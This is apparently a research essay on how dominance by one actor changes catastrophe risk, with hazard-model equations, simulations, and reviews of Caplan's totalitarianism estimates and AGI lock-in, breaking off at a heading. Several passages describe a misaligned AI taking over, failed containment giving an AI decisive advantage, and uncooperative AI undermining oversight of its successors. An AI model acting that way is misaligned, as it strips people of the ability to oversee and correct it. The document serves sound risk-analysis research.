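He argues that the Communist regimes changed because their old leaders died and some of their successors no longer wanted to make the sacrifices needed to keep them going, not because of hardship. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler's regime fell only because it lost a war, and had it survived, it might have had the same trouble with succession.

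Successors lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by cutting itself off, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind, until its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have nothing better to compare it with, and it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it.

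Caplan expects better surveillance to make little difference, because the old regimes were already good at suppressing ordinary dissent. The danger to them came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about technologies that would help with succession, such as brain scans to detect sceptics, genetic screening for obedience, or drugs that let a dictator live for centuries.

He put numbers on the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more:

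| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

By Caplan's estimates, the outcome is 250 times as likely if the world becomes a single country as it is if the world keeps all its countries. Much of that difference is a matter of definition, because a world government can hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are now. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much unification would add to the risk. Caplan also calls his figures guesswork, and he gives a united world a 75 percent chance of avoiding the outcome.

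### How AI could make a regime permanent

Caplan wrote about dictators who might live for centuries, but with advanced AI, a regime might not need its founder to survive at all. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not claim that this will happen.

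A regime would have to do three things: preserve its goals, carry them out, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

A regime could use AI to preserve its founders' goals. A constitution or holy book preserves only words, which later generations can read differently. But an AI system is a digital file, so the regime could store an exact copy of one that understood the founders' aims in detail. It could keep several copies in different places, compare them regularly and replace any damaged copy with the version most of the others shared.

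Suppose that each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption every year, and that the regime repairs all damaged copies at the end of the year. It loses its original goals only if most of the copies become corrupted in the same year:

| Number of copies | Chance of losing the goals in a year | Chance of losing them within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | More than 99.9% |
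| 7 | 1 in 3 million | 29% |
| 11 | 1 in 2 billion | 0.04% |

A few extra copies add a lot of protection if they fail independently, but they don't help if a single hacker or design flaw could corrupt them all.

The stored system could also carry out the goals. In a new situation, officials could ask a system that had the founders' values instead of guessing what the founders would have wanted. The officials themselves could be copies of it. This would solve Caplan's problem of succession, since each new official would be as committed as the last.

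To prevent disruption, a dominant actor would have to deal with what ended earlier regimes. Finnveden and colleagues say past sources of instability include foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. A dominant actor has no foreign rival strong enough to intervene, and AI systems don't die of old age. The actor could also suppress new movements before they became dangerous, or forbid inventions that might encourage them.

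All this assumes the AI stays loyal to the regime. A misaligned AI that took over could use the same methods to preserve goals no human chose. A definition in Riedel's *What is lock-in?* covers both cases, because it requires only a singleton run by artificial general intelligence whose values don't change.

### What could still bring it down

On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names this idea, known as lock-in, as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he had only some informal notes by Riedel to support it.

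One objection is that values could drift even if the file never changed. A system from the first century of the regime might give odd answers about technologies and ways of life that its makers never imagined. The regime could replace it with a better system, but each replacement could also change the values. If each one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing them in some important way, the chance of at least one such change over a thousand replacements would be about 63 percent.

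A regime without rivals could avoid this danger by never upgrading. But it would then be less prepared for surprises from nature, such as a new disease, a huge volcanic eruption or a change in the climate that its old system couldn't model. To last, it would have to balance these two risks, and it could get the balance wrong.

The regime might also split from within. If several people founded it, they could fall out before agreeing on what to preserve. AI officials with identical values would have less to fight about, but they might still disagree about facts, especially if they were far apart and had learned different things. However, a split or a disaster wouldn't necessarily free anyone, because the survivors might rebuild the same regime from a stored copy.

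A stable totalitarian regime would be difficult to establish. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that it would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. AI seems likely to make all of these easier, but no government has ever achieved all of them at once.

### What this implies for the multiplier

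The evidence points in different directions for different catastrophes. For permanent rule by a tiny group, it suggests that dominance by one AI actor would raise the risk (a multiplier above 1). Outcomes vary more under rulers with few checks, and the worst of these rulers have been terrible. Foreign rivals and the deaths of leaders helped end their regimes. Dominance would remove the rivals, and AI could make a leader's death matter much less.

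It is less clear whether concentrated power raises or lowers the risk of extinction. A single great power removes the danger of war between great powers, but one unchecked ruler can make an enormous mistake. History offers hardly any evidence about loss of control to AI, because no past ruler depended on helpers more capable than all of humanity.

We can't use history to estimate how much a dominant actor multiplies the risk of any of the three catastrophes. None of them has ever happened, with or without a dominant actor, so there are no rates to compare. Growth rates, death tolls and the lifespans of kingdoms are substitutes, and nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of catastrophe.

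More history of the same kind wouldn't help much either. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe were 0.1 percent a year among rivals and 0.2 percent under a dominant actor. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a historian would need more than 20,000 years of records from each kind of world, and record-keeping would have to continue through several dozen catastrophes.

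## How to write dominance into a hazard model

History gives us no value for the hazard multiplier, but we can assume one and simulate what would follow. The simplest simulation adds a single number to an ordinary hazard model. It leaves out a lot, most importantly the danger at the moment when one actor takes control.

### One multiplier

Start with the hazard rate in a world of several rivals, λ₀(t), which may rise or fall over time. Let D(t) be a switch that is 1 while one actor is dominant and 0 otherwise. The hazard rate is then:

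λ(t) = λ₀(t) · m^D(t)

When D is 0, m^D is 1 and the hazard stays as it was. When D is 1, the hazard becomes m times as high.

Suppose the baseline hazard is 1 percent a year and one actor becomes dominant after four years. Without dominance, the probability of catastrophe over ten years would be 9.5 percent. If the multiplier m is 2, the cumulative hazard is 4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.02, or 0.16, and the probability is about 15 percent. If m is 0.5, the probability is about 7 percent. The result also depends on when dominance begins. If it began after nine years, an m of 2 would raise the ten-year probability to only 10.4 percent.

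This equation is a special case of the proportional hazards model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972 and medical researchers use to compare treatments. Cox wrote the effect of a treatment as e^(βx), where x is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones. Replacing x with D gives m = e^β. Doubling the hazard (m = 2) means a β of 0.69 and halving it (m = 0.5) means a β of −0.69, so the two effects are equal in size and opposite in direction on the β scale.

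Cox's method lets researchers estimate β without knowing the shape of the baseline hazard. Each time a patient dies, the researchers compare that patient with everyone still alive. They can't do this for dominance because there are no catastrophes to compare, so they have to assume both λ₀ and m.

"Proportional" means that m stays the same however long dominance has lasted and however high the baseline is. That is doubtful. A new dominant actor might be dangerous while it is still suppressing its rivals and much safer once it feels secure. A programmer can allow for this by letting the multiplier depend on u, the number of years since dominance began:

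m(u) = m_late + (m_early − m_late) · e^(−u/τ)

Here τ sets how fast the multiplier moves from its early value to its late one. If it starts at 3 and falls towards 0.5, with τ at five years and a constant baseline, the average multiplier depends heavily on the period:

| Years of dominance | Average multiplier |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.75 |

Two people could agree on every number in the model and still judge this kind of dominance differently, because it would look dangerous to someone who cares about the next five years and fairly safe to someone who cares about the next fifty.

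### Degrees of dominance

D can also take values between 0 and 1, so that it measures how close the leader is to dominance. It could be based on the leader's share of the world's AI capability. For instance, D might be 0 below a share of 40 percent and 1 above 90 percent, rising linearly in between. At 65 percent, D is 0.5 and the multiplier is the square root of m, so if full dominance quadruples the hazard, a D of 0.5 doubles it.

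Another rule uses L, the leader's lead over its nearest rival in months:

D = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L − L₀)/w))

L₀ is the lead at which D is 0.5, and w sets how gradually D changes with the lead. The table uses made-up values of 12 months for L₀ and 3 months for w.

| Lead | D | Multiplier if m = 4 | Multiplier if m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
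| 12 months | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 18 months | 0.88 | 3.39 | 0.29 |
| 24 months | 0.98 | 3.90 | 0.26 |

The leader's share of total capability accounts for coalitions better than its lead in months does. A leader with 40 units of capability is far ahead of any one of six rivals with 10 units each, but the six together have 60 units, and a lead in months compares the leader with only one of them.

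A lead is easier to estimate in months, but the same number of months means a bigger gap in capability when AI progress speeds up, so it would be safer to measure the lead in doublings of capability.

With either rule, the hazard moves steadily from its old level to its new one as the leader pulls ahead. Preventive war doesn't fit this pattern, because its danger peaks before the leader is secure. An extra term can put a peak in the middle:

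λ = λ₀ · m^D · b^(4D(1 − D))

The exponent 4D(1 − D) is 0 when D is 0 or 1, and it is 1 when D is 0.5, so b is the extra danger at the halfway point. If m is 0.5 and b is 3, the hazard is 1.9 times the baseline when D is 0.25 and 2.1 times when D is 0.5. A leader that stalled at a D of 0.75 would still leave the hazard at 1.4 times the baseline, even though full dominance would cut it to half the baseline.

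### Separate causes

Dominance should make some dangers worse and others better, so a more useful model gives each cause of catastrophe, c, its own baseline hazard and its own multiplier:

λ(t) = Σ λ_c(t) · m_c^D(t)

The sign Σ means adding up over all the causes. Under full dominance, the total hazard is the sum of λ_c × m_c, and without dominance it is the sum of λ_c. Dividing the first by the second gives the overall multiplier, M:

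M = Σ w_c · m_c, where w_c = λ_c / Σ λ_c

The weight w_c is the share of the baseline hazard that comes from cause c. The overall multiplier is therefore an average of the multipliers for each cause, weighted by these shares.

In the made-up example below, two forecasters agree on how dominance would affect each danger and disagree only about which dangers are large to begin with.

| Cause | Multiplier | Share of baseline hazard, forecaster A | Share of baseline hazard, forecaster B |
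|---|---|---|---|
| War between rivals | 0.25 | 60% | 10% |
| Misuse by small groups | 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
| Loss of control to AI | 1 | 15% | 40% |
| Power seizure | 5 | 5% | 40% |
| **Overall multiplier** | | **0.65** | **2.48** |

Forecaster A concludes that dominance cuts the risk by a third, while forecaster B concludes that dominance more than doubles it. Much of the disagreement about dominance could be of this kind, and arguing about the effects of dominance wouldn't settle it.

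The overall multiplier, M, also changes over time as the weights change, so Cox's assumption can fail for the total hazard even when it holds for each cause. Suppose loss of control starts with a hazard of 0.9 percent a year and a multiplier of 0.5, and power seizure starts with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a multiplier of 4. M is then 0.85. If safety research later cuts the loss-of-control hazard to 0.1 percent, M rises to 2.25, even though both multipliers stay the same.

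A programmer who combines separate causes with degrees of dominance has to apply D to each cause's multiplier before adding the causes up. Suppose war makes up 70 percent of the baseline hazard and has a multiplier of 0.25, while power seizure makes up 30 percent and has a multiplier of 4. Full dominance then gives an M of 1.375. For a leader halfway to dominance, taking the square root of that total gives 1.17, but the correct figure is 0.95, so a moderate lead slightly lowers the risk even though full dominance raises it.

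Multiplication fails for dangers that hardly exist without dominance, because their baseline hazard is zero or close to it. For example, permanent rule of the whole world by one small group may be close to impossible while strong rivals remain. It is simpler to give such a danger its own hazard, which the program adds only when D is above 0, than to invent a multiplier in the thousands.

The baseline hazards can come from published forecasts, which usually give a probability over some period. If P is the probability and T the number of years, the matching constant hazard is −ln(1 − P)/T. poppinfresh (2022) guesses in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* that war between great powers has a 1 to 2 percent chance of causing an existential disaster by 2100. Over 78 years, that is a hazard of about 0.013 to 0.026 percent a year.

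poppinfresh built this figure up from specific pathways and expects some of the inputs to change by a factor of ten with more research. One pathway is a war that humanity survives in a weakened state, only for another disaster to finish it off. Causes therefore interact. If dominance prevented great power wars, it would also make pandemics and other later disasters less deadly, and the multipliers for those causes should include that benefit once and only once.

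The numerical model leaves out international tension that never leads to war, because its effects are too uncertain. Tension makes it harder for countries to cooperate and speeds up the development of weapons, but it might also speed up the development of defences and keep countries from all adopting the same bad policy.

### Four states and a dangerous transition

The equations so far treat dominance as something that is present or absent at a given moment, without saying how it starts or ends. A model with four states fills this gap:

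- **Several actors**, where rivals can still check one another
- **One dominant actor**
- **Recovery**, where dominance has ended and power is divided again
- **Catastrophe**, which no simulated world ever leaves

Recovery is a separate state from the first because a world that has escaped dominance may have strong new safeguards, or it may have weak institutions and a lot of dangerous technology left over from the old regime.

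Worlds move between the states at these rates:

| From | To | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Catastrophe | λ |
| Several actors | One dominant actor, or catastrophe with probability p | a |
| One dominant actor | Catastrophe | mλ |
| One dominant actor | Recovery | r |
| Recovery | Catastrophe | λ_R |
| Recovery | One dominant actor, or catastrophe with probability p | b |

The new element is the step hazard p, the probability that the rise to dominance causes a catastrophe. Toby Ord discusses such "transition risks" in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books.

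A multiplier alone leaves p out because it acts on a hazard rate, and a hazard rate produces risk only as time passes. The switch from several actors to one takes no time in the model. However large m is, it adds nothing at that instant. If dominance certainly arrives once and lasts until the end of the period, the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − (1 − p) · e^(−H)

H is the sum of the cumulative hazards before and after the transition. Suppose the baseline hazard is 0.5 percent a year, dominance arrives after ten years, and m is 0.2. Over fifty years, H is 0.05 + 0.04, or 0.09. Without dominance, H would be 0.25, which gives a 22 percent chance of catastrophe.

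| Chance of catastrophe in the transition (p) | Chance of catastrophe over fifty years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 27% |

In this example, dominance cuts the hazard by four-fifths, but it still raises the total risk over the fifty years if p, the probability of catastrophe during the transition, is above about 15 percent. The general break-even value of p is 1 − e^(−(1 − m)H₀), where m is the fraction of the hazard that remains under dominance and H₀ is the baseline hazard accumulated over the years of dominance. This value rises as dominance lasts longer, so a longer period of safety can justify a more dangerous transition.

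No single multiplier can account for p, because the right adjustment depends on how long dominance lasts. With an m of 0.2 and a p of 10 percent, the combined multiplier would have to be 4.4 for five years of dominance, 0.73 for forty and about 0.31 for two hundred.

An actor might also try to become dominant and fail. If every attempt carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, five attempts carry a 23 percent chance, even if none succeeds. A programmer can include failed attempts by using *a* for the rate of attempts and adding a third outcome, in which the world goes back to having several actors.

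Recovery matters most when dominance is dangerous. If a period of dominance can end only in catastrophe or recovery, the chance that it ends in catastrophe is mλ/(mλ + r), where mλ is the hazard under dominance and r is the recovery rate, which is zero under complete lock-in. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, that chance is 20 percent if the recovery rate is 4 percent a year and 91 percent if it is 0.1 percent.

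The program can't use a regime's age to determine whether rule by a tiny group is permanent. One solution is to record a catastrophe when recovery becomes practically impossible, and to give that event its own rate within mλ. Someone who doesn't count permanent rule by a tiny group as a catastrophe would put those worlds in a fifth state, in which extinction could still happen but recovery could not.

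In a model with fixed rates, dominance is also as likely to end in its first year as in any later year it reaches, but real regimes may take time to weaken. If r is 4 percent a year, dominance lasts 25 years on average and has an 18 percent chance of ending within five years. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, describes a remedy from epidemiology, where the same problem arises with the length of infections. The remedy is to divide one state into a chain of stages. If dominance has four stages and each ends at a rate of 16 percent a year, the average is still 25 years, but the chance that dominance ends within five years drops to about 1 percent.

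### Running the simulation

A program can follow one imaginary world at a time:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain number: the baseline hazards, the multipliers, p and the rates of movement between states.
2. Start at year 0 with several actors.
3. Add up the rates of every move that is possible from the current state.
4. Advance the clock by a short step, such as a month. The chance that the world moves during the step is 1 − e^(−total rate × length of step).
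5. If it moves, choose the move at random in proportion to the rates. If the move is a rise to dominance, draw again, and with probability p make it a catastrophe.
6. Go back to step 3 until a catastrophe happens or the period ends. Record the final state, the date and the cause.
7. Repeat from step 1 many thousands of times. The fraction of worlds that end in catastrophe is the estimated probability.

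If λ is 0.5 percent a year and a is 5 percent a year, for example, the total rate out of the first state is 5.5 percent a year. The chance of a move in the first month is about 0.46 percent, and 91 percent of first moves are attempts to reach dominance.

The next table gives exact probabilities of catastrophe over fifty years for a simple case, which a reader can use to test a program. The case keeps those two rates and sets r at 2 percent, λ_R at 0.5 percent and b at zero. If nobody could become dominant, the probability would be 22.1 percent.

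| | p = 0% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 17.6% | 21.4% | 25.2% |
| m = 1 | 22.1% | 25.7% | 29.3% |
| m = 2 | 30.0% | 33.2% | 36.4% |

Increasing p from 0 to 10 percent more than cancels the benefit of halving the hazard. After fifty years in the run with m = 0.5 and p = 5 percent, 38 percent of worlds are under a dominant actor, 34 percent have recovered, 6 percent never left the first state and 21 percent have had a catastrophe.

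Ten thousand worlds are too few to tell 21.4 percent from 22.1 percent reliably, because chance alone moves each estimate by about 0.4 percentage points. A hundred thousand would be enough. Running each set of numbers twice, once with *a* at its drawn value and once with *a* at zero, also helps, because the difference between the two runs is the effect of dominance in that world.

If the program draws m in the first step so that every value between 0.25 and 4 is equally likely, 80 percent of the draws are above 1, which builds in an assumption that dominance is probably harmful. Drawing the logarithm of m evenly between log 0.25 and log 4 instead makes halving as likely as doubling.

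Some of the numbers should also be correlated. If alignment is very hard, λ and p are probably both high, and drawing them separately would produce too few scenarios in which both are high. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) recommends Markov chains (models of movement between states, like the one above) together with Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random draws) and copulas, which link several uncertain numbers without changing the range of any one of them.

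### What existing risk models include

No known published simulation has a dedicated multiplier for dominance. Gan's race model includes a hazard rate and the number of labs, but the number matters mainly because it changes how fast the labs go. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes AI risk modelling in general as fragmented. Most published estimates measure what AI systems can do, which is an input to a risk model, not a probability of harm.

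An early attempt to map the whole route to disaster made dominance a requirement. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which failures must combine to cause an accident. Catastrophe happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

- AI that improves itself can become superintelligent
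- people build such an AI
- containment fails, which gives the AI a decisive strategic advantage
- people fail to make its goals safe
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals

Each condition is either true or false, and Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because too little was known. In hazard terms, the baseline without a dominant AI is zero, so no multiplier could represent the tree. Other actors can influence the conditions. For instance, one AI might stop another from gaining a decisive advantage, or a competing team might interfere with an AI's goals. But the tree leaves out slow disempowerment by many AI systems, none of which dominates. Barrett and Baum also assume that losing control to a superintelligent AI isn't a catastrophe in itself, so the tree's top event is narrower than the list of catastrophes that matter for dominance.

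Later models often quantify the safeguards. In a bow-tie model, one of the methods that Touzet and colleagues review, several threats lead to one central event, such as loss of control, with barriers along each path. The usual calculation multiplies the chance of a threat by the chance that each barrier fails. BlueDot Impact's *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, a four-week course project, similarly compares the capabilities of AI models with the measures that protect against them, but it does not compare stronger and weaker developers.

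Dominance could enter a barrier model by making barriers fail together, even if no single barrier gets worse. Suppose a threat must get past three barriers, each of which fails half the time. If three independent organisations run them, all three barriers fail together 12.5 percent of the time. If one dominant company runs them and a single bad decision disables all three, they fail together 50 percent of the time, a multiplier of 4. Touzet and colleagues complain that published risk estimates tend to overlook such dependence between events.

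EleutherAI has a model that does include relative power, but between kinds of AI work instead of between companies. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into a cooperative part, which helps people oversee the next generation, and an uncooperative part, which makes oversight harder. Three processes decide which part grows:

- cooperative work accidentally produces some uncooperative AI
- uncooperative AI passes its behaviour on to its successors
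- people and cooperative AI detect and fix some of the misbehaviour

In the main case, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk. The simulation draws values for seven uncertain parameters, discards combinations in which people's ability to observe misbehaviour is currently changing implausibly fast, and runs the rest far into the future. The uncooperative share stays below 10 percent in about 35 percent of these runs.

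Discarding implausible combinations of numbers would also be useful in a dominance model. A combination is probably wrong if it implies that somebody would almost certainly have become dominant by now.

EleutherAI's equations include neither the number of developers nor a hazard rate for catastrophe. The model also measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years, so a programmer would have to assume how fast AI labour grows before combining the model with a yearly hazard.

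One of its side results suggests a way to add dominance. When the spread of uncooperative behaviour varies over time, fewer worlds stay safe, because a bad spell can do lasting damage and a good spell brings little lasting benefit. The share of safe worlds falls from 35 to 20 percent with large, occasionally extreme swings of 40 percent, but only to 25 percent with swings of 20 percent. If four equally large developers each had independent swings of 40 percent, the overall swings would average out to about 20 percent, whereas one dominant developer would produce the full 40 percent. This inference is rough, and it no longer holds if the developers share methods and go wrong together.

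*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has a category called "polarity", which distinguishes harm caused by a single AI from harm that arises when several interact. Polarity is qualitative, and it describes how the harm happens rather than who is strongest, since a single AI can cause a disaster even in a world with many equal developers.

Ord's idea of a risk factor comes closest to a general way of scoring dominance. EA Forum's *existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls anything that decreases it a security factor. Dominance could be either. Ord measures a factor by imagining it removed and estimating how much the total risk would fall. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he puts the total existential risk over the next century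 at one in six and guesses that removing any chance of great power war would cut it by about a tenth, which makes great power war a risk factor of about 1.7 percentage points.

That is a difference between two probabilities, while m is a ratio of two hazard rates. Converting Ord's figures gives a cumulative hazard of 0.182 with the threat of great power war and 0.163 without it, a ratio of about 1.12. This estimate takes into account relations between the strongest countries, but not how many there are or their relative strength.

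The two measures can also rank dangers differently, because a risk factor depends on how likely the condition is. Suppose the risk over a century is 10 percent without dominance, and dominance throughout the century would triple the hazard, raising the risk to 27 percent. The multiplier is 3 however likely dominance is, but removing a 5 percent chance of dominance lowers the total risk by about 0.9 percentage points, while removing a 50 percent chance lowers it by about 8.6 points.

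Risk factors overlap, so Ord warns that their contributions needn't add up to the total risk. Preventing dominance might also prevent a war fought to stop it, so adding the full benefit of preventing dominance to the full benefit of preventing war would count that war twice.

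## What value the multiplier could take, and how it can mislead

No source gives a value for m, but a forecaster can calculate one from smaller judgements and see which of them affects it most. The example below does this for four causes of catastrophe. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to check, and are not estimates.

### One judgement that reverses the answer

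In the example, a world with several rivals faces a total hazard of 1.3 percent a year. Dominance nearly eliminates the hazard of war and cuts the hazard of misuse and accidents by 70 percent, but it multiplies the hazard of power seizure by eight.

The effect on misalignment is disputed. The multiplier for misalignment is 1.5 if the main change is that no rival can check the leader's system, and 0.5 if the main change is that the leader no longer has to race.

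| Cause | Yearly hazard among rivals | Under dominance, if the lost check matters more | Under dominance, if the end of the race matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.6% | × 1.5 = 0.90% | × 0.5 = 0.30% |
| War | 0.3% | × 0.1 = 0.03% | × 0.1 = 0.03% |
| Misuse and accidents | 0.3% | × 0.3 = 0.09% | × 0.3 = 0.09% |
| Power seizure | 0.1% | × 8 = 0.80% | × 8 = 0.80% |
| **Total** | **1.3%** | **1.82%** | **1.22%** |
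| **Overall multiplier** | | **1.40** | **0.94** |

Two people could agree on the other seven inputs and still disagree about whether dominance is dangerous, because they disagree about the misalignment multiplier. The overall multiplier is 1 when the misalignment multiplier is about 0.63. So dominance makes this world safer only if the end of the race cuts the misalignment hazard by more than about 37 percent, after allowing for the loss of outside checks.

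Power seizure makes up a thirteenth of the hazard among rivals but 44 to 66 percent of the hazard under dominance. Someone who doesn't count permanent rule by a tiny group as a catastrophe would drop that row, which lowers the hazard among rivals to 1.2 percent and the overall multiplier to 0.85 or 0.35. Dominance then looks safer in both columns, so in this example the definition of catastrophe matters as much as the dispute about misalignment.

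The 8 is also a guess. If the lost check matters more, dominance is more dangerous overall as long as the multiplier for power seizure is above 2.8. If the end of the race matters more, the multiplier has to be above 8.8.

### Fifty years of the example

Suppose the world starts with several rivals, one actor becomes dominant at a rate of 3 percent a year, and its dominance then lasts. As in the four-state model, λ is the baseline hazard (1.3 percent here), a is the rate at which dominance arises and p is the danger of the transition. T is the number of years. The probability of catastrophe is:

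P = 1 − e^(−(λ+a)T) − (1 − p) · a · [e^(−mλT) − e^(−(λ+a)T)] / (λ + a − mλ)

The two terms after the 1 represent the worlds that survive. The first group never had a dominant actor or a catastrophe. The second group survived until one actor became dominant, then survived the transition and the years that followed. The formula divides by zero when m is exactly 1 + a/λ, or about 3.3 here, but a program can avoid this by changing m very slightly.

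The result for m = 0.5 and p = 0 can be checked using e^(−2.15), which is 0.116, and e^(−0.325), which is 0.723. The first group is 11.6 percent of worlds. The second is 0.03 × 0.606 / 0.0365, or 49.8 percent. Together they make 61.5 percent, which leaves a 38.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe in the transition (p) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.5% | 47.8% | 60.8% |
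| 10% | 43.5% | 51.9% | 63.6% |
| 20% | 48.5% | 55.9% | 66.3% |

If nobody could ever become dominant, the probability of catastrophe would also be 47.8 percent. Halving the hazard therefore lowers the probability by about nine percentage points, but a 10 percent danger in the transition adds five back. If that danger, p, is about 19 percent, it cancels the whole reduction.

The effects are smaller than a factor of two partly because dominance usually arrives late or not at all. About 62 percent of worlds reach it within the fifty years.

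A reader who finds a 48 percent chance of catastrophe much too high can divide all the baseline hazards by ten. The probability is then 6.3 percent at m = 1, 9.2 percent at m = 2 and 4.8 percent at m = 0.5. Changing m still moves the probability in the same direction, and by a larger proportion than before.

### Fast progress and double counting

Fast AI progress could produce both dominant actors and catastrophes, even if dominance had no effect on the danger. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Fast progress is also dangerous in itself. In Gan's model, three racing labs face an average hazard of about 21 percent a month if a full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months, and less than 3 percent a month if it lasts 36 months.

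Suppose half of possible worlds have fast progress and a hazard of 2 percent a year, and 80 percent of those have a dominant actor. The other half have slow progress and a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, and 20 percent of those have a dominant actor. Dominance doesn't change the hazard in either group. But the average hazard is 1.7 percent in worlds with a dominant actor and 0.8 percent in the rest, so a comparison that ignores the speed of progress gives an m of 2.1.

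Comparing only worlds with the same speed of progress gives the correct multiplier of 1. A simulation should therefore sample the speed of progress first, use it to set both the baseline hazard and the rate at which dominance arises, and only then apply the multiplier, m.

It is easy to count the same harm twice when the baseline comes from a published forecast, because most forecasts already include the chance that one actor dominates. Suppose the forecasters behind the example's hazards expected dominance to hold half the time. Their 0.1 percent for power seizure would then be the average of the hazard among rivals, b, and the hazard under dominance, 8b. That average is 4.5b, so b is about 0.022 percent and the hazard under dominance is about 0.18 percent, not the 0.8 percent that comes from multiplying the forecast by 8.

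Correcting all four causes in this way lowers the overall multiplier from 1.40 to 0.72, even though the four separate multipliers stay the same. It falls only because the forecaster no longer applies them to figures that already included them.

Causes can also overlap. If a president uses AI to seize power and the AI then takes over, the catastrophe could count as power seizure or misalignment. Either choice works, but a multiplier of 8 for power seizure and one of 1.5 for misalignment shouldn't both include it.

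### Danger that belongs to the race

*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a two-thirds chance that the leading AI project will try to make one nation dominant. It puts the chance of existential catastrophe at three-quarters if the project tries this, and at one-quarter if the project aims for a world where no nation dominates. Together these figures give an overall 58 percent chance of catastrophe.

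Converting the two conditional probabilities into cumulative hazards and dividing them gives a multiplier of about 4.8. But the three-quarters probability is for an attempt at dominance, and many of those attempts fail. The essay attributes the extra danger to cutting corners on safety and to the potential for misuse. Cutting corners happens during the race, so it should be counted in p or the baseline, while misuse could continue after somebody has won.

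In the fifty-year example, this choice hardly affects the total. An m of 4.8 with no danger in the transition gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, and a p of 75 percent followed by an m of 0.5 gives 76 percent. For a world where one actor has just become dominant, though, the chance of catastrophe over the next fifty years is 96 percent in the first version and 28 percent in the second. The first suggests that breaking up the dominant actor is worth almost any sacrifice, while the second suggests that the most dangerous period has already passed.

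The essay's categories also don't match a comparison of one dominant actor with several rivals. In one of its "multipolar" stories, all the nuclear powers jointly build a single superintelligence in one data centre complex. Nobody outside that coalition could check it, so this arrangement might reasonably count as dominance in a simulation.

### Why dominant worlds look safer than they are

A simulation can also make dominance look safer than it is. Suppose m is 1, so that dominance has no effect, and a programmer sorts the fifty-year runs by whether anyone ever became dominant. Catastrophe occurs in 34 percent of the runs with a dominant actor and 70 percent of the rest. Converting these percentages into cumulative hazards gives an apparent multiplier of 0.35.

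The difference arises because a world has to survive until somebody becomes dominant before it can enter the first group, so all the early catastrophes fall in the second. Medical researchers call this immortal time bias. Patients who live long enough to receive a treatment will seem to benefit from it even if it does nothing. The bias here is strong enough to hide real harm. With an m of 2, 55 percent of the runs with a dominant actor end in catastrophe, which still looks better than 70 percent.

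Dividing the number of catastrophes in each state by the years that worlds spend in that state removes the bias. With m at 1, this gives 1.3 percent a year both before and after dominance.

### One number for an unknown sign

Suppose m is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A programmer who wants a single value might choose 1, which is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. Dominance would then make no difference in the simulation, although in this example it certainly does make a difference and only the direction is unknown.

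Fixing m at 1 also gives the wrong probability. The average of 38.5 and 60.8 percent is 49.7 percent, compared with 47.8 percent at m = 1. A government that could prevent dominance, but didn't know which value of m was right, would face slightly less risk by preventing it, at 47.8 percent. If it could first find out which value was right, it would prevent dominance only when m was 2, and its average risk would fall to about 43 percent. Research that settled whether dominance raises or lowers the risk would therefore reduce the average risk by almost five percentage points, but a simulation with m fixed at 1 would show no benefit from it.

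Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages mislead in forecasts of out-of-control AI when the uncertainty in the conditional probabilities covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk is about 1.6 percent, but Bates prefers to show the whole spread of possible values. It makes sense to show the spread for m too, because its average can be well above 1 even if half the plausible values are below 1.

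### What race models can supply

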